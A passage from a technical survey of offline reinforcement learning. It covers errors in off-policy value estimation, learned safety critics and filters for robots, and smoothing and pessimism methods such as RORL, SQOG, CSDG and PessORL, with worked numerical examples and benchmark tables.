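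If the policy visits some state-action pair 100 times as often as that pair appears in the log, and γ = 0.99, the middle term is 400,000 · ε. True values lie between −100 and 100, so ε must be far below 0.00025 for the bound to be useful. If ε is zero, the middle term is zero however large C is. Adding features to the critic does not reliably reduce ε, because the critic must then also represent the Bellman updates of all the new functions it can express.

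Chang and colleagues trained networks to produce features with a small ε and good coverage, and tested these features on control tasks with camera images. With features from two general-purpose methods, the error sometimes grew very large as the number of rounds increased. The same happened with their own method when they removed either the term for ε or the term for coverage.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure coverage. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, call the right definition unclear even for linear critics and propose one based on how features change from step to step. *Q-MMR* (2026) instead learns weights for the logged data and uses their mean square to measure coverage. The mean square is 1 if every weight is 1, but 100 if 1% of the transitions have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight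 of 0. A user can calculate this number from the data, whereas calculating C requires knowing where the policy would go.

### More data, worse estimates

*Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) derives exactly how errors grow in linear FQE. Ignoring the effects of noise and regularisation, T rounds of FQE multiply the initial weight error by (γL)^T, where the matrix L depends on the logged features and those of the next states and actions. In the example with A and B, L is 1.2.

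They also prove that the error stays bounded if the data resemble the policy's behaviour closely enough. The proof requires the mean square of the next-step features to be less than 1/γ² times that of the logged features in every direction of feature space. At γ = 0.99, the next-step value can be only about 2% larger. In the example, the ratio is 1.6 when the log contains both transitions equally often, which is above this limit, and 1.008 when they occur as often as they would under the policy, which is within it.

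To see whether this matters in practice, Wang and colleagues trained a policy online for each of six simulated tasks. They used the last hidden layer of the policy's critic as features, which should have been well suited to representing that policy's values. They started with a dataset of a million steps from the policy itself and added steps from random or weaker policies. They also chose the regularisation strength that gave the smallest true error, which requires access to the environment.

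The table gives the root mean squared error of least-squares temporal difference learning, a related method that solves for the weights directly. Each figure is an average over five repetitions.

| Robot | Typical true value | No random steps | 0.5 million | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

The original million steps stayed in the dataset, so the additional data made the estimates worse. For the walker, the error reached 20% of the typical value even though a third of the data came from the policy being evaluated. FQE also generally became less accurate with random data, and its error grew exponentially in some runs with data from weaker policies.

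Wang and colleagues tested whether fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) could distinguish the original policy from four weaker ones in each task. For each pair, they compared FQE's error on the original policy with the true gap in value between the two policies. The error was smaller than the gap in only five of 24 comparisons, four of them on the half-cheetah task, and it exceeded 1,000 in nine.

Errors above 1,000 are so much larger than gaps of at most 146 that it doesn't matter if this criterion is too strict. It may be, because the error is averaged over individual states and some of it would cancel in an average over starting states, and because two of the hopper's supposedly weaker policies were slightly better than the original. A more important limitation is that the features stayed fixed, whereas a neural network can change its features during FQE.

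### A small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Without true values, a natural check on an estimate is its *Bellman error*, the difference between Q(s,a) and the expected value of its target. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why this check is unreliable. If Δ is the error in the value, then

Bellman error at (s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ · average of Δ(s′,a′)

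Errors in the same direction at successive steps largely cancel in the Bellman error. At γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. The average size of the Bellman error is about 1 if the estimate is off by +1 or −1 at random, and also if it is 100 too high everywhere. In general, an average Bellman error of 1 allows an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

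The Bellman error on an incomplete log can be zero even when the value estimates are badly wrong. Suppose all rewards are 0, the discount factor is 0.99, and the log contains only a transition from A to B. Estimates of 49.995 for A and 50.5 for B satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on that log, although both true values are 0. The error goes undetected because the log has no transition out of B against which to check B's estimate.

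Fujimoto and colleagues also compared three ways of training a value function on a million transitions from the policy under evaluation: minimising the Bellman error directly, FQE, and fitting the observed returns. Bellman errors rose in that order, but direct minimisation gave higher value errors than FQE. The problem became worse when the data came from another policy. FQE evaluated policies effectively in these tests, which used neural networks, so using it need not always lead to the failures that Wang and colleagues found with fixed features.

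### Choosing a policy by its predicted value

A user who only wants the best policy needs the right ranking, and errors shared by all the estimates do not change the ranking. Suppose one policy is worth 100 and another 90, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are independent, the worse policy gets the higher estimate 36% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, this falls to 13%. Policies that visit similar states probably share more of their errors than policies that behave very differently, so FQE should be better at ranking small variations of one policy. But the true differences between such variations are also likely to be small, which makes them harder to rank.

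Choosing the policy with the highest predicted return favours overestimates, as in best-of-N sampling, so the chosen policy's predicted return tends to be too high. With 32 equally good policies and independent errors of the same size, the prediction is too high by about 41 on average.

*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) checks coverage before comparing value estimates. For each algorithm, it keeps the 10% of saved policies whose actions are most typical of the log, then selects the one with the highest fitted Q evaluation (FQE) value. It measures how typical the actions are at logged patient states, so the filter can exclude a policy that prescribes unusual settings to familiar patients. But it does not check whether a long series of ordinary-looking choices would lead to states missing from the log.

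### Safety values near zero

A safety critic classifies a state as safe or unsafe by the sign of its estimated value. This value, also called the *reachability value*, is the smallest safety margin g the agent will encounter if it acts as safely as it can, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. An estimate is *false-safe* if it is positive or zero when the true value is negative, and *false-unsafe* if it is negative when the true value is positive or zero. A false-unsafe estimate stops the robot unnecessarily, while a false-safe estimate lets it continue into a situation from which it cannot recover.

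Most safety filters require a value slightly above zero, which lets fewer unsafe states pass but causes more false alarms. Suppose the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 reduces the chance that a state with a true value of −0.05 passes as safe from 31% to 7%. But it also raises the chance that a safe state with a true value of 0.15 triggers an alarm from 7% to 31%. This calculation assumes that the errors average to zero and have the same spread everywhere, and neither assumption is likely to hold in unfamiliar states.

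*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a world model trained on offline data can produce values that rate unsafe states as safe. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid a region that no trajectory in the data entered. When the model predicted the car driving into that region, its next predicted image showed the car in a safe place, and the safety critic learned from this impossible jump.

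Their remedy, UNISafe, treats very uncertain predictions as failures. An ensemble of networks predicts the next internal state, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty u. The safety margin becomes

min{ g, κ · (ū − u) }

where ū is the highest uncertainty allowed and κ is a positive scaling factor. The critic then learns to avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar situations as well as actions that lead to known failures.

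Seo and colleagues set ū by *conformal prediction*, which derives a threshold from trajectories held back from training. With 99 of these trajectories and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest uncertainty score. A new trajectory from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but not how often an unfamiliar situation stays below the threshold, for example because all the networks make the same mistake. It also does not cover disturbances or altered images.

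The filter's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold. When the data contained no failures, the filter flagged 95% of the car's unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3. They also tested filters on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting positions.

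| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Share filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL-style safety critic | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| Ordinary safety critic | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating out random noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe reduced failures by a third compared with an ordinary safety critic trained on the same data, but it intervened about five times as often and still failed in one attempt out of five. CQL's pessimism did not help, perhaps because it lowers the values of unfamiliar actions without identifying which situations are dangerous. The filter in the last row had slightly fewer failures, but the arm often did not finish because the filter did not distinguish missing knowledge from randomness.

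### Adjusting the threshold during use

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, also train the safety critic on data collected in advance, but they adjust the filter while the robot acts. After each step, their method, ACoFi, compares the predicted safety value Q(s,a) with the target that the safety Bellman equation gives for the new observation:

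R = (1−γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), V(s′) }

ACoFi records by how much Q(s,a) exceeded R and calculates a high quantile q of these overestimates. It accepts the task policy's next action only if that action's Q-value exceeds

q + γc + (1−γ) · g(s)

where c is the lowest safety value the user will accept. When overestimates exceed q more often than a chosen rate, ACoFi moves to a higher quantile, so the threshold rises.

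With a target rate of 20%, the next learned safety value falls below ACoFi's predicted lower bound on at most 20% of steps in the long run. This guarantee does not require new data to resemble the training data, so it still holds for unfamiliar inputs and changed dynamics. However, it is weaker over short runs. If the method starts at the target rate and uses the paper's learning rate of 0.05, the share of steps below the bound could be as high as 37% after 100 steps and 21.7% after 1,000.

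The larger limitation is that the guarantee applies to the learned value and does not establish true safety. R contains the critic's estimate for the next state, so errors can cancel as they do in the Bellman error. Suppose Q and V are both too high by 0.5 everywhere, and V(s′) is smaller than g(s). At γ = 0.98, the target is then too high by 0.49, so ACoFi records an overestimate of only 0.01. A false reading that persists for several steps could have the same effect.

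Huriot and colleagues trained a critic for a car with constant speed and exact steering, then disturbed both at random. With a fixed threshold, the learned safety value was too low on 3.4 steps per run, and the ACoFi filter reduced this to 2.4. When they disturbed only the steering, ACoFi reduced the count from 4.8 to 1.7. On a harder task with movable obstacles, the strictest setting reduced it from 140 to 20 per 1,000 steps, but the car reached 0.80 goals per run, compared with 1.16 for the fixed threshold and 5.92 without a filter. These safety counts all rely on the learned critic, so they do not measure how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

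### Learning a lower bound

Another approach trains the critic so that its remaining errors are mostly false-unsafe. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, do this for robots with known equations of motion and known obstacle positions, so they need no logged data. They train a function W that should satisfy two conditions:

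- W never exceeds the current margin g.
- Wherever W is at least 0, some control keeps W from falling as the robot moves.

A robot that starts in a state with W ≥ 0 can then keep W at or above zero, and because g ≥ W, it never reaches a failure state. Every state with W ≥ 0 is therefore safe. The network's structure enforces the first condition almost exactly, and training penalises violations of the second while raising W as far as possible.

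The usual method instead penalises any deviation from the equation that the true value satisfies. This can go wrong because an incorrect function may violate the equation only at isolated kinks, which a loss computed at sampled points will miss. For example, 1 − |x| and |x| − 1 are both zero at x = ±1 and both have a slope of size 1 everywhere except at x = 0, so a loss that depends only on the size of the slope is the same for both. Jang and Xiao prove that, in the obstacle problem without disturbances, a function that satisfies the equation everywhere except at such kinks is never below the true value, so its errors are false-safe.

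W was tested on a simulated car in twelve obstacle settings. In the nine settings where the car never had more than six obstacles nearby, W classified no unsafe states as safe, led to no collisions, and recognised at least 96.7% of the truly safe states. Its only failures were in the three more crowded settings. All six competing methods classified unsafe states as safe or led to collisions in at least one setting. For a drone with ten state variables, W led to collisions in at most 0.16% of test flights, but with dense obstacles it recognised only 79% of a reference set of safe states.

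Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee for the trained network, because training may not satisfy the second condition everywhere. Even with a perfect W, the guarantee would hold only for the exact state and obstacle positions. A perturbed reading that places the robot further from a wall than it really is could still cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe.

### Safety critics on unfamiliar ground

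Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a safety critic online, on simulated runs of a four-legged robot. It predicts whether the robot will avoid a failure, such as a fall, over the next H steps. An output of zero corresponds to a predicted probability of 50%, but this should not be read as the actual risk, because every training batch contains a fixed share of unsafe examples, however rare they have become. If 1% of states are unsafe but they make up half of each batch, the critic will, other things being equal, predict a 50% risk for a state with a real risk of 1%, which would make the filter cautious.

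The researchers trained the critic on flat ground and tested the complete agent on both flat and uneven ground, with action noise and sudden pushes. It succeeded more often than similar agents with no filter or with one that looks only one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. Longer predictions were harder to learn, and with 50 steps the filter became too cautious on unfamiliar ground. These results are purely experimental and give no guarantee for perturbed or unseen inputs. Because the tests measured the whole agent, which trained together with the filter, a better policy may also account for part of the gain.

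### Value models for robot tasks

Robot manipulation episodes are often labeled only with whether the task succeeded. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) evaluates policies from recorded episodes with such labels. In the basic version of the method, a state k steps before success has the value 1 − 2γ^k, so lower is better. At γ = 0.99, the value is zero about 69 steps before success, so its sign depends on γ and does not show whether the policy will succeed.

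Many episodes end because time runs out, and counting them all as failures makes a policy look worse than it is. One method first calculates values in successful episodes, then uses them for similar states in unfinished ones. On two simulated tasks and a cloth-folding task, it tracked progress better than standard methods. But it depends on the critic's smoothness, and a critic that is too smooth might give a jammed peg the same value as one about to slide into its hole.

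*Robo-ValueRL* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the quality of a value model predicts the success of a policy trained with it. The model estimates progress through a task from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate rises by more than a set margin after an action, the system labels the action good and trains the policy to associate it with high quality. The labels therefore depend on small differences between two estimates, as an advantage does.

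They trained three versions on offline data from two real tasks, inserting a chip and taking apart blocks. The versions received no earlier images, five, or 30. Four of the reliability measures were:

- *Ordering:* how often the value is higher in a later stage of the task than in the one before
- *Drop rate:* how often the value falls noticeably during a successful attempt
- *Drop size:* how far the value falls per step, on average, during a successful attempt
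- *Error response:* how far the value falls below normal progress after a mistake

| Earlier images | Ordering | Drop rate | Drop size | Error response | Chip success | Block success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 0.073 | 0.74 | 35.2 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 0.067 | 0.70 | 41.1 | 46% | 60% |
| 30 | 95.1% | 0.069 | 0.66 | 35.8 | 30% | 42% |

The version with five earlier images was best on most measures and led to the most successful policies on both tasks. Xia and colleagues conclude that reliability strongly predicts later performance. The result is promising, but it rests on three versions whose ordering scores differ by half a percentage point. The version with 30 images was better than the one with none on both drop measures and on error response, yet their policies did about equally well, so these measures did not predict how those two would compare.

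The system also used its value model to select good segments from new robot trials. After one round of this training, the version with five images scored 56% on chip insertion, compared with 40% for the other version, but both reached 70% on the block task when they used the same strict selection rule. After three rounds, chip insertion reached 86%. None of the reliability measures involves altering the images, so a model could score well on all of them and still reverse its labels when the lighting changes.

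## Which training methods make value estimates steadier, and at what cost?

A value model whose labels can reverse when the lighting changes needs different training, and the two main methods are smoothing and pessimism. Smoothing trains a critic or a policy to give similar outputs for neighbouring inputs. Pessimism lowers value estimates away from the logged data. The two can conflict because smoothing extends the values of logged states into the same regions. RORL, which held up best against the targeted attacks on walking robots, uses both. Layer normalisation mainly addresses a separate problem, the growth of value estimates far from the data.

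### How RORL trains its critics and its policy

RORL has ten critics and one policy. Each critic's loss has three terms:

- *Bellman error:* the squared difference between Q(s,a) and a bootstrapped target, which uses the lowest of the ten estimates for the next state
- *Smoothing:* a penalty on changes in Q when the state moves slightly and the logged action stays the same
- *Uncertainty penalty:* a term that lowers Q at perturbed states where the critics disagree

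For the smoothing term, let δ = Q(ŝ,a) − Q(s,a) be the change caused by a perturbation of size ε. The penalty is the largest value, over the permitted states ŝ, of

0.8 · max(δ, 0)² + 0.2 · min(δ, 0)²

The term squares each change in the value estimate and penalizes a rise four times as heavily as an equal fall, so a fall of 2 gets the same penalty as a rise of 1. Yang and colleagues chose these weights because overestimates do more harm in offline training. The term therefore does less to keep a positive estimate from turning negative than to keep a negative one from turning positive. In a safety critic, that would mean more needless stops and fewer missed dangers.

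The term also changes both estimates, so when Q(ŝ,a) is too high, training lowers it and raises Q(s,a) toward it. This probably explains why RORL did poorly when the researchers gave no weight to falls in value, a setting they say can lead to overestimates at logged actions.

The uncertainty penalty uses a random perturbed state ŝ and the policy's own action â there. It trains each critic towards

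Q(ŝ,â) − λ · u

where u is the standard deviation of the ten estimates. This target moves with the estimate. If Q is 100, u is 2 and λ is 1, the target is 98, but once the estimate reaches 98 the target is 96, unless the critics have come to agree. Only agreement, or the Bellman error at nearby logged actions, stops the decline. Yang and colleagues therefore reduce λ during training, for example from 2 to 0.1 on one hopper dataset, and warn that too large a penalty can make the whole value function negative.

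The policy is trained to maximise the lowest of the ten estimates at logged states, with a bonus for randomness. A smoothing term in its loss penalises the largest difference between its action probabilities at s and at any permitted ŝ.

In practice, RORL looks for the worst perturbation by drawing 10 or 20 random ones and keeping the most harmful. A gradient search found much more damaging attacks in the earlier tests, but when Yang and colleagues used one in half of the training steps, the results were very similar and training took about two and a half times as long. They suggest that training for three million steps may have narrowed the difference between the two methods.

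### Why smoothing can hide a cliff

Suppose the true value is +5 up to an edge and −0.2 beyond it. The log contains states up to 0.02 before the edge and none past it. With ε = 0.05, the smoothing term trains the critic to predict almost +5 for states up to 0.03 past the edge. No logged transition starts there, so the Bellman loss has no term that directly corrects these predictions, and even a tiny smoothing weight can produce the error if training is long.

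If the log covers both sides, the weight matters. Take one state on each side, close enough for smoothing to link them, with estimates q₁ and q₂. Training with a smoothing weight k minimises

(q₁ − 5)² + (q₂ + 0.2)² + k · (q₁ − q₂)²

The average of the two estimates stays at 2.4, while the gap between them shrinks from 5.2 to 5.2/(1 + 2k). The estimate for the unsafe state becomes positive once k exceeds about 0.042. RORL's weight on this term is only 0.0001, so the term barely smooths a sharp drop in value that appears in the logged data, but it also does little to flatten a critic whose Bellman targets vary sharply between nearby states. If a perturbation raises Q by 10, the term adds 0.008 to the loss, as much as a Bellman error of 0.09.

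Experiments support the warning about smoothing alone. Yang and colleagues added critic and policy smoothing to EDAC, which has no penalty at perturbed states. On the walker, the smoothing helped slightly against attacks of size 0.2 to 0.3 but significantly reduced the overall score under attack. Adding the same terms to IQL helped slightly on the walker and the hopper and had little effect on the half-cheetah. These tests recorded rewards, so they do not show whether high values had spread beyond the data.

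For linear critics, RORL also has a proven limit on lost reward that is tighter than the one for PBRL, an earlier ensemble method that penalises unfamiliar actions only at logged states. The limit is tighter because the smoothing term counts as extra data. With a single feature, the uncertainty of an estimate is proportional to 1/√Λ, where Λ is a sum of squared features, and smoothing adds the squared feature differences between s and ŝ. If this raises Λ from 100 to 121, the uncertainty falls by 9%. But the proof assumes that the Bellman targets at s and ŝ are nearly equal. That assumption fails at a cliff, where smoothing is most dangerous, so the guarantee does not hold there.

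### Which part of RORL does the work?

In tests without perturbation, RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 half-cheetah, hopper and walker datasets. EDAC's published average, with 10 to 50 critics, is 82.9, but it averaged 71.2 when Yang and colleagues limited it to ten critics. SAC-10, the method they built RORL on, averaged 50.8.

On the half-cheetah, Yang and colleagues switched off RORL's uncertainty penalty because ten critics were already pessimistic enough, so RORL and SAC-10 differ there only in the smoothing terms. Without attacks, the two methods scored almost the same. Over the five kinds of attack on medium data, RORL averaged 43.6 and SAC-10 41.1, a gain of 2.5 points from smoothing. On the walker, with the penalty on, RORL's gain was 40 points.

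The researchers then removed one part of the method at a time on the walker task. The last column averages over all five attacks, including one the table leaves out.

| Version | Random noise | Policy change, gradient | Lowest Q, 50 tries | Lowest Q, gradient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RORL | 94.1 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| No Q smoothing | 92.7 | 57.3 | 62.2 | 40.2 | 68.7 |
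| No policy smoothing | 92.8 | 48.6 | 67.1 | 39.3 | 65.3 |
| Penalty at logged states only | 74.1 | 44.1 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 52.4 |
| No uncertainty penalty | 68.4 | 37.6 | 35.9 | 22.0 | 45.2 |

The uncertainty penalty mattered most and Q smoothing least. However, much of the penalty's benefit has little to do with perturbations. Without the penalty, the agent's unperturbed score fell close to that of an ordinary ensemble, and it scored only 68.4 under random noise, which barely affects the full version. The penalty may have helped mainly by making offline training succeed at all.

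The small effect of Q smoothing is also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the ten critics, which already steady the estimate, but the smoothing term's tiny weight of 0.0001 could be another reason. Removing the term also changes the attack, because the lowest-Q search uses the agent's own critics and is less reliable when they are rougher. The benefit against a fixed attacker could therefore be larger than the table suggests. Most importantly, the ablation measured reward, not how far the critics' estimates moved.

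RORL took 29.6 seconds per thousand training steps, compared with 12.7 for SAC-10 and 32.4 for CQL. At those speeds, three million steps take about 25 hours with RORL and 11 with SAC-10. Q smoothing was the slowest of the added parts, and Yang and colleagues suggest dropping it when computing time is limited. This advice may not suit someone who needs a steady critic, for example to decide when to stop a robot, because it is based only on the agent's reward.

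RORL also works better on some tasks than on others. On a dataset of a simulated hand turning a pen, collected partly with a policy that imitates people, RORL scored 35.7 and PBRL scored 74.9. On expert data for moving a ball, RORL scored 47.8 and plain imitation scored 101.3. A version of RORL for ant mazes, without Q smoothing, averaged slightly higher than IQL over six datasets, but it scored only 16.3 on one of the two large mazes, where IQL scored 39.6.

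### Smoothing over actions

Newer smoothing methods often leave the state alone and vary the action. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, argue that many offline methods underestimate good actions just because the log lacks them. Their method, SQOG, builds on TD3+BC and has the critic loss

( Q(s,a) − target )² + β · ( Q(s, a + η) − Q(s,a) )²

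where η is random noise. In the second term, training treats Q(s,a) as fixed, so only the estimate for the noisy action moves. Actions range from −1 to 1 and η from −0.5 to 0.5, so the noise can be as large as a quarter of the whole range.

Yao and colleagues tested accuracy on a pendulum with two joints and one motor. They took the two most frequent states in the log, varied the action in steps of 0.01 and compared each critic's estimates with returns from simulation. In both states, the best actions were missing from the log. TD3+BC estimated their values badly, while SQOG was accurate in most cases. On the hopper and the half-cheetah, the gap between estimated and true values shrank during training. But the researchers normalised both sets of values before comparing them, which can hide a constant offset, so this test is weak evidence about the sign of a raw estimate.

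The two results that Yao and colleagues call safety guarantees are much weaker than that name suggests. One repeats the bound from DOGE, which limits the gap between two learned values, not the gap between a learned value and the true one. The other is that a continuous critic is uniformly continuous on a closed, bounded region, which is true of any continuous function, however steep. Their argument that a neighbouring action supplies a good target also assumes that the true values are uniformly continuous, but true values can jump.

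Smoothing over actions can also weaken the signal that policy extraction needs. TD3+BC and SQOG both follow the slope of Q in the action. For a linear critic with fixed targets, SQOG's extra term multiplies the slope by

v / ( v + β · m )

where v is the variance of the logged actions and m is the mean square of the noise. With SQOG's usual settings, β is 0.5 and m is about 0.15. If the logged actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope keeps 77% of its size, but if the standard deviation is 0.1, it keeps only 12%. A neural network can bend between actions and may lose less.

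SQOG's performance depends heavily on the amount of noise. Over six datasets, it averaged 30.8 without noise, 79.7 with its usual noise and 56.2 with much larger noise. The noise-free score is far below TD3+BC's average of 63.1 on the same datasets, probably because SQOG imitates the logged data less strongly and relies on smoothing to compensate. However, the noise-free version scored best on one half-cheetah dataset.

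Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization*, put the smoothing into the Bellman target instead. Their method, CSDG, trains V on logged actions with an expectile, as IQL does. At the next state it also adds small noise to one copy of the policy's action and larger noise to another, and averages the two Q-values to get a smoothed value S. The target is

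r + γ · [ V(s′) + 0.25 · ( S(s′) − V(s′) ) ]

An overestimate of 4 at the action with larger noise raises S by 2 and the bracket by 0.5. If the same error recurs at every step and γ = 0.99, the estimates end up about 50 too high, compared with 198 if S replaced V completely. The paper proves this kind of limit for the distance between CSDG's values and those of a critic trained only on logged actions, but both may be far from the true values.

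CSDG had the smallest absolute value error of four methods on a hopper dataset. It also earned more reward than IQL, TD3+BC and CQL when Gaussian noise disturbed the observations or actions on three datasets. Since CSDG also earned more without noise, its higher reward under noise does not show that noise reduced its reward less. The test did not include a targeted search for harmful disturbances or measure changes in the critic. Training CSDG with more noise than usual lowered its average score from 94.9 to 84.7 over six locomotion datasets, and from 58.6 to 40.1 over two large ant mazes.

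Adding CSDG to IQL raised the total score over nine datasets from 692 to 757. Fu and colleagues achieved about the same gain just by making IQL's policy extraction rule follow the slope of Q. CSDG's policy loss also uses this slope, so if the combined version used that loss, the gain may not come from the smoother target.

The next table compares unperturbed scores. The locomotion column covers 12 datasets that all four methods share.

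| Method | Smooths over | Locomotion average | Ant maze average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | States | 79.3 | 65.1 |
| CSDG | Actions | 73.0 | 74.3 |
| SQOG | Actions | 70.7 | Not reported |
| IQL | Nothing | 59.9 | 65.4 |

CSDG has the highest locomotion total in its own comparison, but that comparison leaves out RORL, which scored 1,286 across all 15 locomotion datasets to CSDG's 1,199. However, RORL used ten critics and three times as many training steps, while SQOG trains in about 0.4 hours and CSDG takes little longer than IQL. For protection against sensor errors, the more important difference is that neither SQOG nor CSDG trains the critic to give similar values at neighbouring states (second column).

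### Lowering values at unseen states

*Dealing with the Unknown* introduces PessORL, which extends CQL's pessimism from unfamiliar actions to unfamiliar states. It first trains several models to predict the next state. Where their predictions disagree, PessORL treats the state as unfamiliar and gives it a larger weight w(s). It then adds to CQL's loss a multiple of

log Σₛ w(s) · exp V(s) − average of V over logged states

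The first part is a soft maximum, so it mostly lowers states with high values. Suppose one state has an unfamiliarity weight of 0.2 and a value of 5, and another has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 1. The more familiar state receives 93% of the downward push, because e⁵ is about 55 times e¹. When values are in the hundreds, a difference of 10 between two states multiplies the push by about 22,000, which can easily outweigh any difference in familiarity. The first part also lowers good logged states, so the second part has to offset that.

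PessORL did better than CQL and plain imitation when tested from random starting points in mazes where every logged route started at the same point, which is a fairly direct test of unfamiliar states. Over 16 locomotion datasets, PessORL averaged 61.6 and CQL averaged 55.1, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On expert half-cheetah data, PessORL scored 71.3, compared with 80.2 for CQL and 94.2 for plain imitation. The paper attributes such results to value estimates that are too low.

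*Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces CSVE, a method that lowers V without directly penalising Q. CSVE uses a learned model to predict where the policy would go one step after each logged state, then lowers V at those predicted states and raises it at logged ones. It performed better on robot benchmarks than earlier methods that lower Q. Predicting only one step avoids the errors that build up in long simulated sequences, but nothing directly lowers values at states further from the data than these predictions, which a false sensor reading could produce.

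Both papers prove that their penalties give lower bounds on the true values, but neither proof covers states with no data. CSVE's theorem requires every penalised state to have nonzero probability under the data distribution. PessORL's theorem assumes exact knowledge of the rewards and dynamics, and the penalty strength it permits shrinks to zero as the data density at any state approaches zero. PessORL notes that no bound is possible outside the dataset when the rewards and dynamics are estimated from data. A low value at an unseen state is therefore a precaution rather than an estimate of the return.

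### Penalties that change the sign of an advantage

CSVE uses Q − V to weight the logged actions, so a penalty on V alone shifts every advantage at a state. In the version of the theory with one table entry per state, each update sets

V(s) = average Q − α · ( d(s)/d_log(s) − 1 )

where d and d_log are the frequencies of the state among the penalised states and in the log. Suppose α is 0.1 and a state is three times as common among the penalised states. V is then 0.2 too low relative to Q, and an action with an advantage of −0.1 appears to have +0.1. At a state that is half as common, V is 0.05 too high, so an advantage of +0.03 becomes −0.02.

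With advantage-weighted regression, such a shift changes only how much each state counts in training, as at the delivery robot's junction. With an inverse temperature of 3, the first state's weights rise by 82% and the second's fall by 14%, so the state that the method treats as less familiar gains influence on training. A sign filter would do worse, because it would imitate a bad action at the first state and discard a good one at the second.

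A penalty that lowers Q but leaves a separate V network unchanged also lowers the advantage. With Q = 10.3 and V = 10, a penalty of 0.5 on Q changes the advantage from +0.3 to −0.2. If the penalty lowers all actions equally, they may all look worse than average. Adding RORL's uncertainty penalty to IQL would carry this risk. RORL avoids it because its policy uses Q directly and needs no V. Computing V as the policy's average of the penalised Q-values would also cancel any part of the penalty that all actions share.

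### Steering the agent back to the data

Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS, changes the policy's actions at unfamiliar states without adjusting the value estimates there. It adds noise to a logged state s to produce ŝ, then uses a learned dynamics model to predict where the policy's action would lead from ŝ. Training favours actions that lead to the state that followed s in the log, with more weight on next states that have high values. This correction uses value estimates for familiar states, so a wrong value at ŝ does no direct harm, but the model's prediction from ŝ must still be accurate.

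In the comparison by Yang, Chen and colleagues, SCAS averages 85.0 on nine locomotion datasets, between IQL's 76.9 and CSDG's 91.1. On the ant mazes it averages 68.5, slightly above IQL's 65.4. These benchmarks test the correction only when the agent reaches unfamiliar states on its own, because they do not deliberately place it in them.

Steering back and policy smoothing train conflicting responses to the same input. Suppose a line-following robot's sensor reads 0.1 to the right. If wind has pushed the robot there, it should steer left, but if the sensor is wrong and the robot is on the line, steering left takes it off course. RORL trains the policy to act at the shifted state ŝ as it would at the original state s, which is right when the sensor is faulty. SCAS trains it to correct the displacement, which is right when wind has moved the robot. A policy that receives only one reading cannot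 tell the two cases apart. It would need earlier readings or a second sensor, and a user without them has to decide whether displacement or sensor error is more likely.

### Good behaviour with the wrong rewards

Pessimism can keep an agent near the data even when the rewards are useless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) set the rewards to zero or reversed their sign, and on many benchmark datasets the agents still performed well and behaved safely. The paper's explanation is that pessimism favours policies that can stay within the data for a long time, and common ways of collecting data leave few bad policies that can do so.

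For example, suppose every reward in a hopping robot's log is zero and the algorithm assigns −1 per step to anything outside the log. With γ = 0.99, staying upright within the data forever is worth 0, and a fall that leaves the data after ten steps is worth about −90. The robot therefore learns to stay upright although no reward encourages it. If the log also contained long periods of lying on the ground, lying there would be worth 0 too, and training would no longer favor staying upright.

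Given this result, good performance is weaker evidence that the value estimates are accurate. In the example, the sign of the estimate depends on whether the log covers what comes next, not on how well the robot is hopping. Another drawback is that the same effect that makes training resist wrong rewards can make it resist correct ones when the best action lies outside the data.

### What a certificate can guarantee

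Smoothing and pessimism reduce average losses during training, so individual states can remain sensitive. A certificate bounds how much the estimate can change around one input at a time. The simplest way to compute one is to pass a range of inputs through the network. Suppose an input of 0.5 can vary by 0.2 and two hidden units both copy it, so each lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If the estimate is 0.3 plus the first unit minus the second, it is always 0.3. But a calculation that treats the units as independent gives a range from −0.1 to 0.7, which cannot rule out a negative estimate. Convex relaxation can account for some of these dependencies, which makes the range tighter but takes longer to compute.

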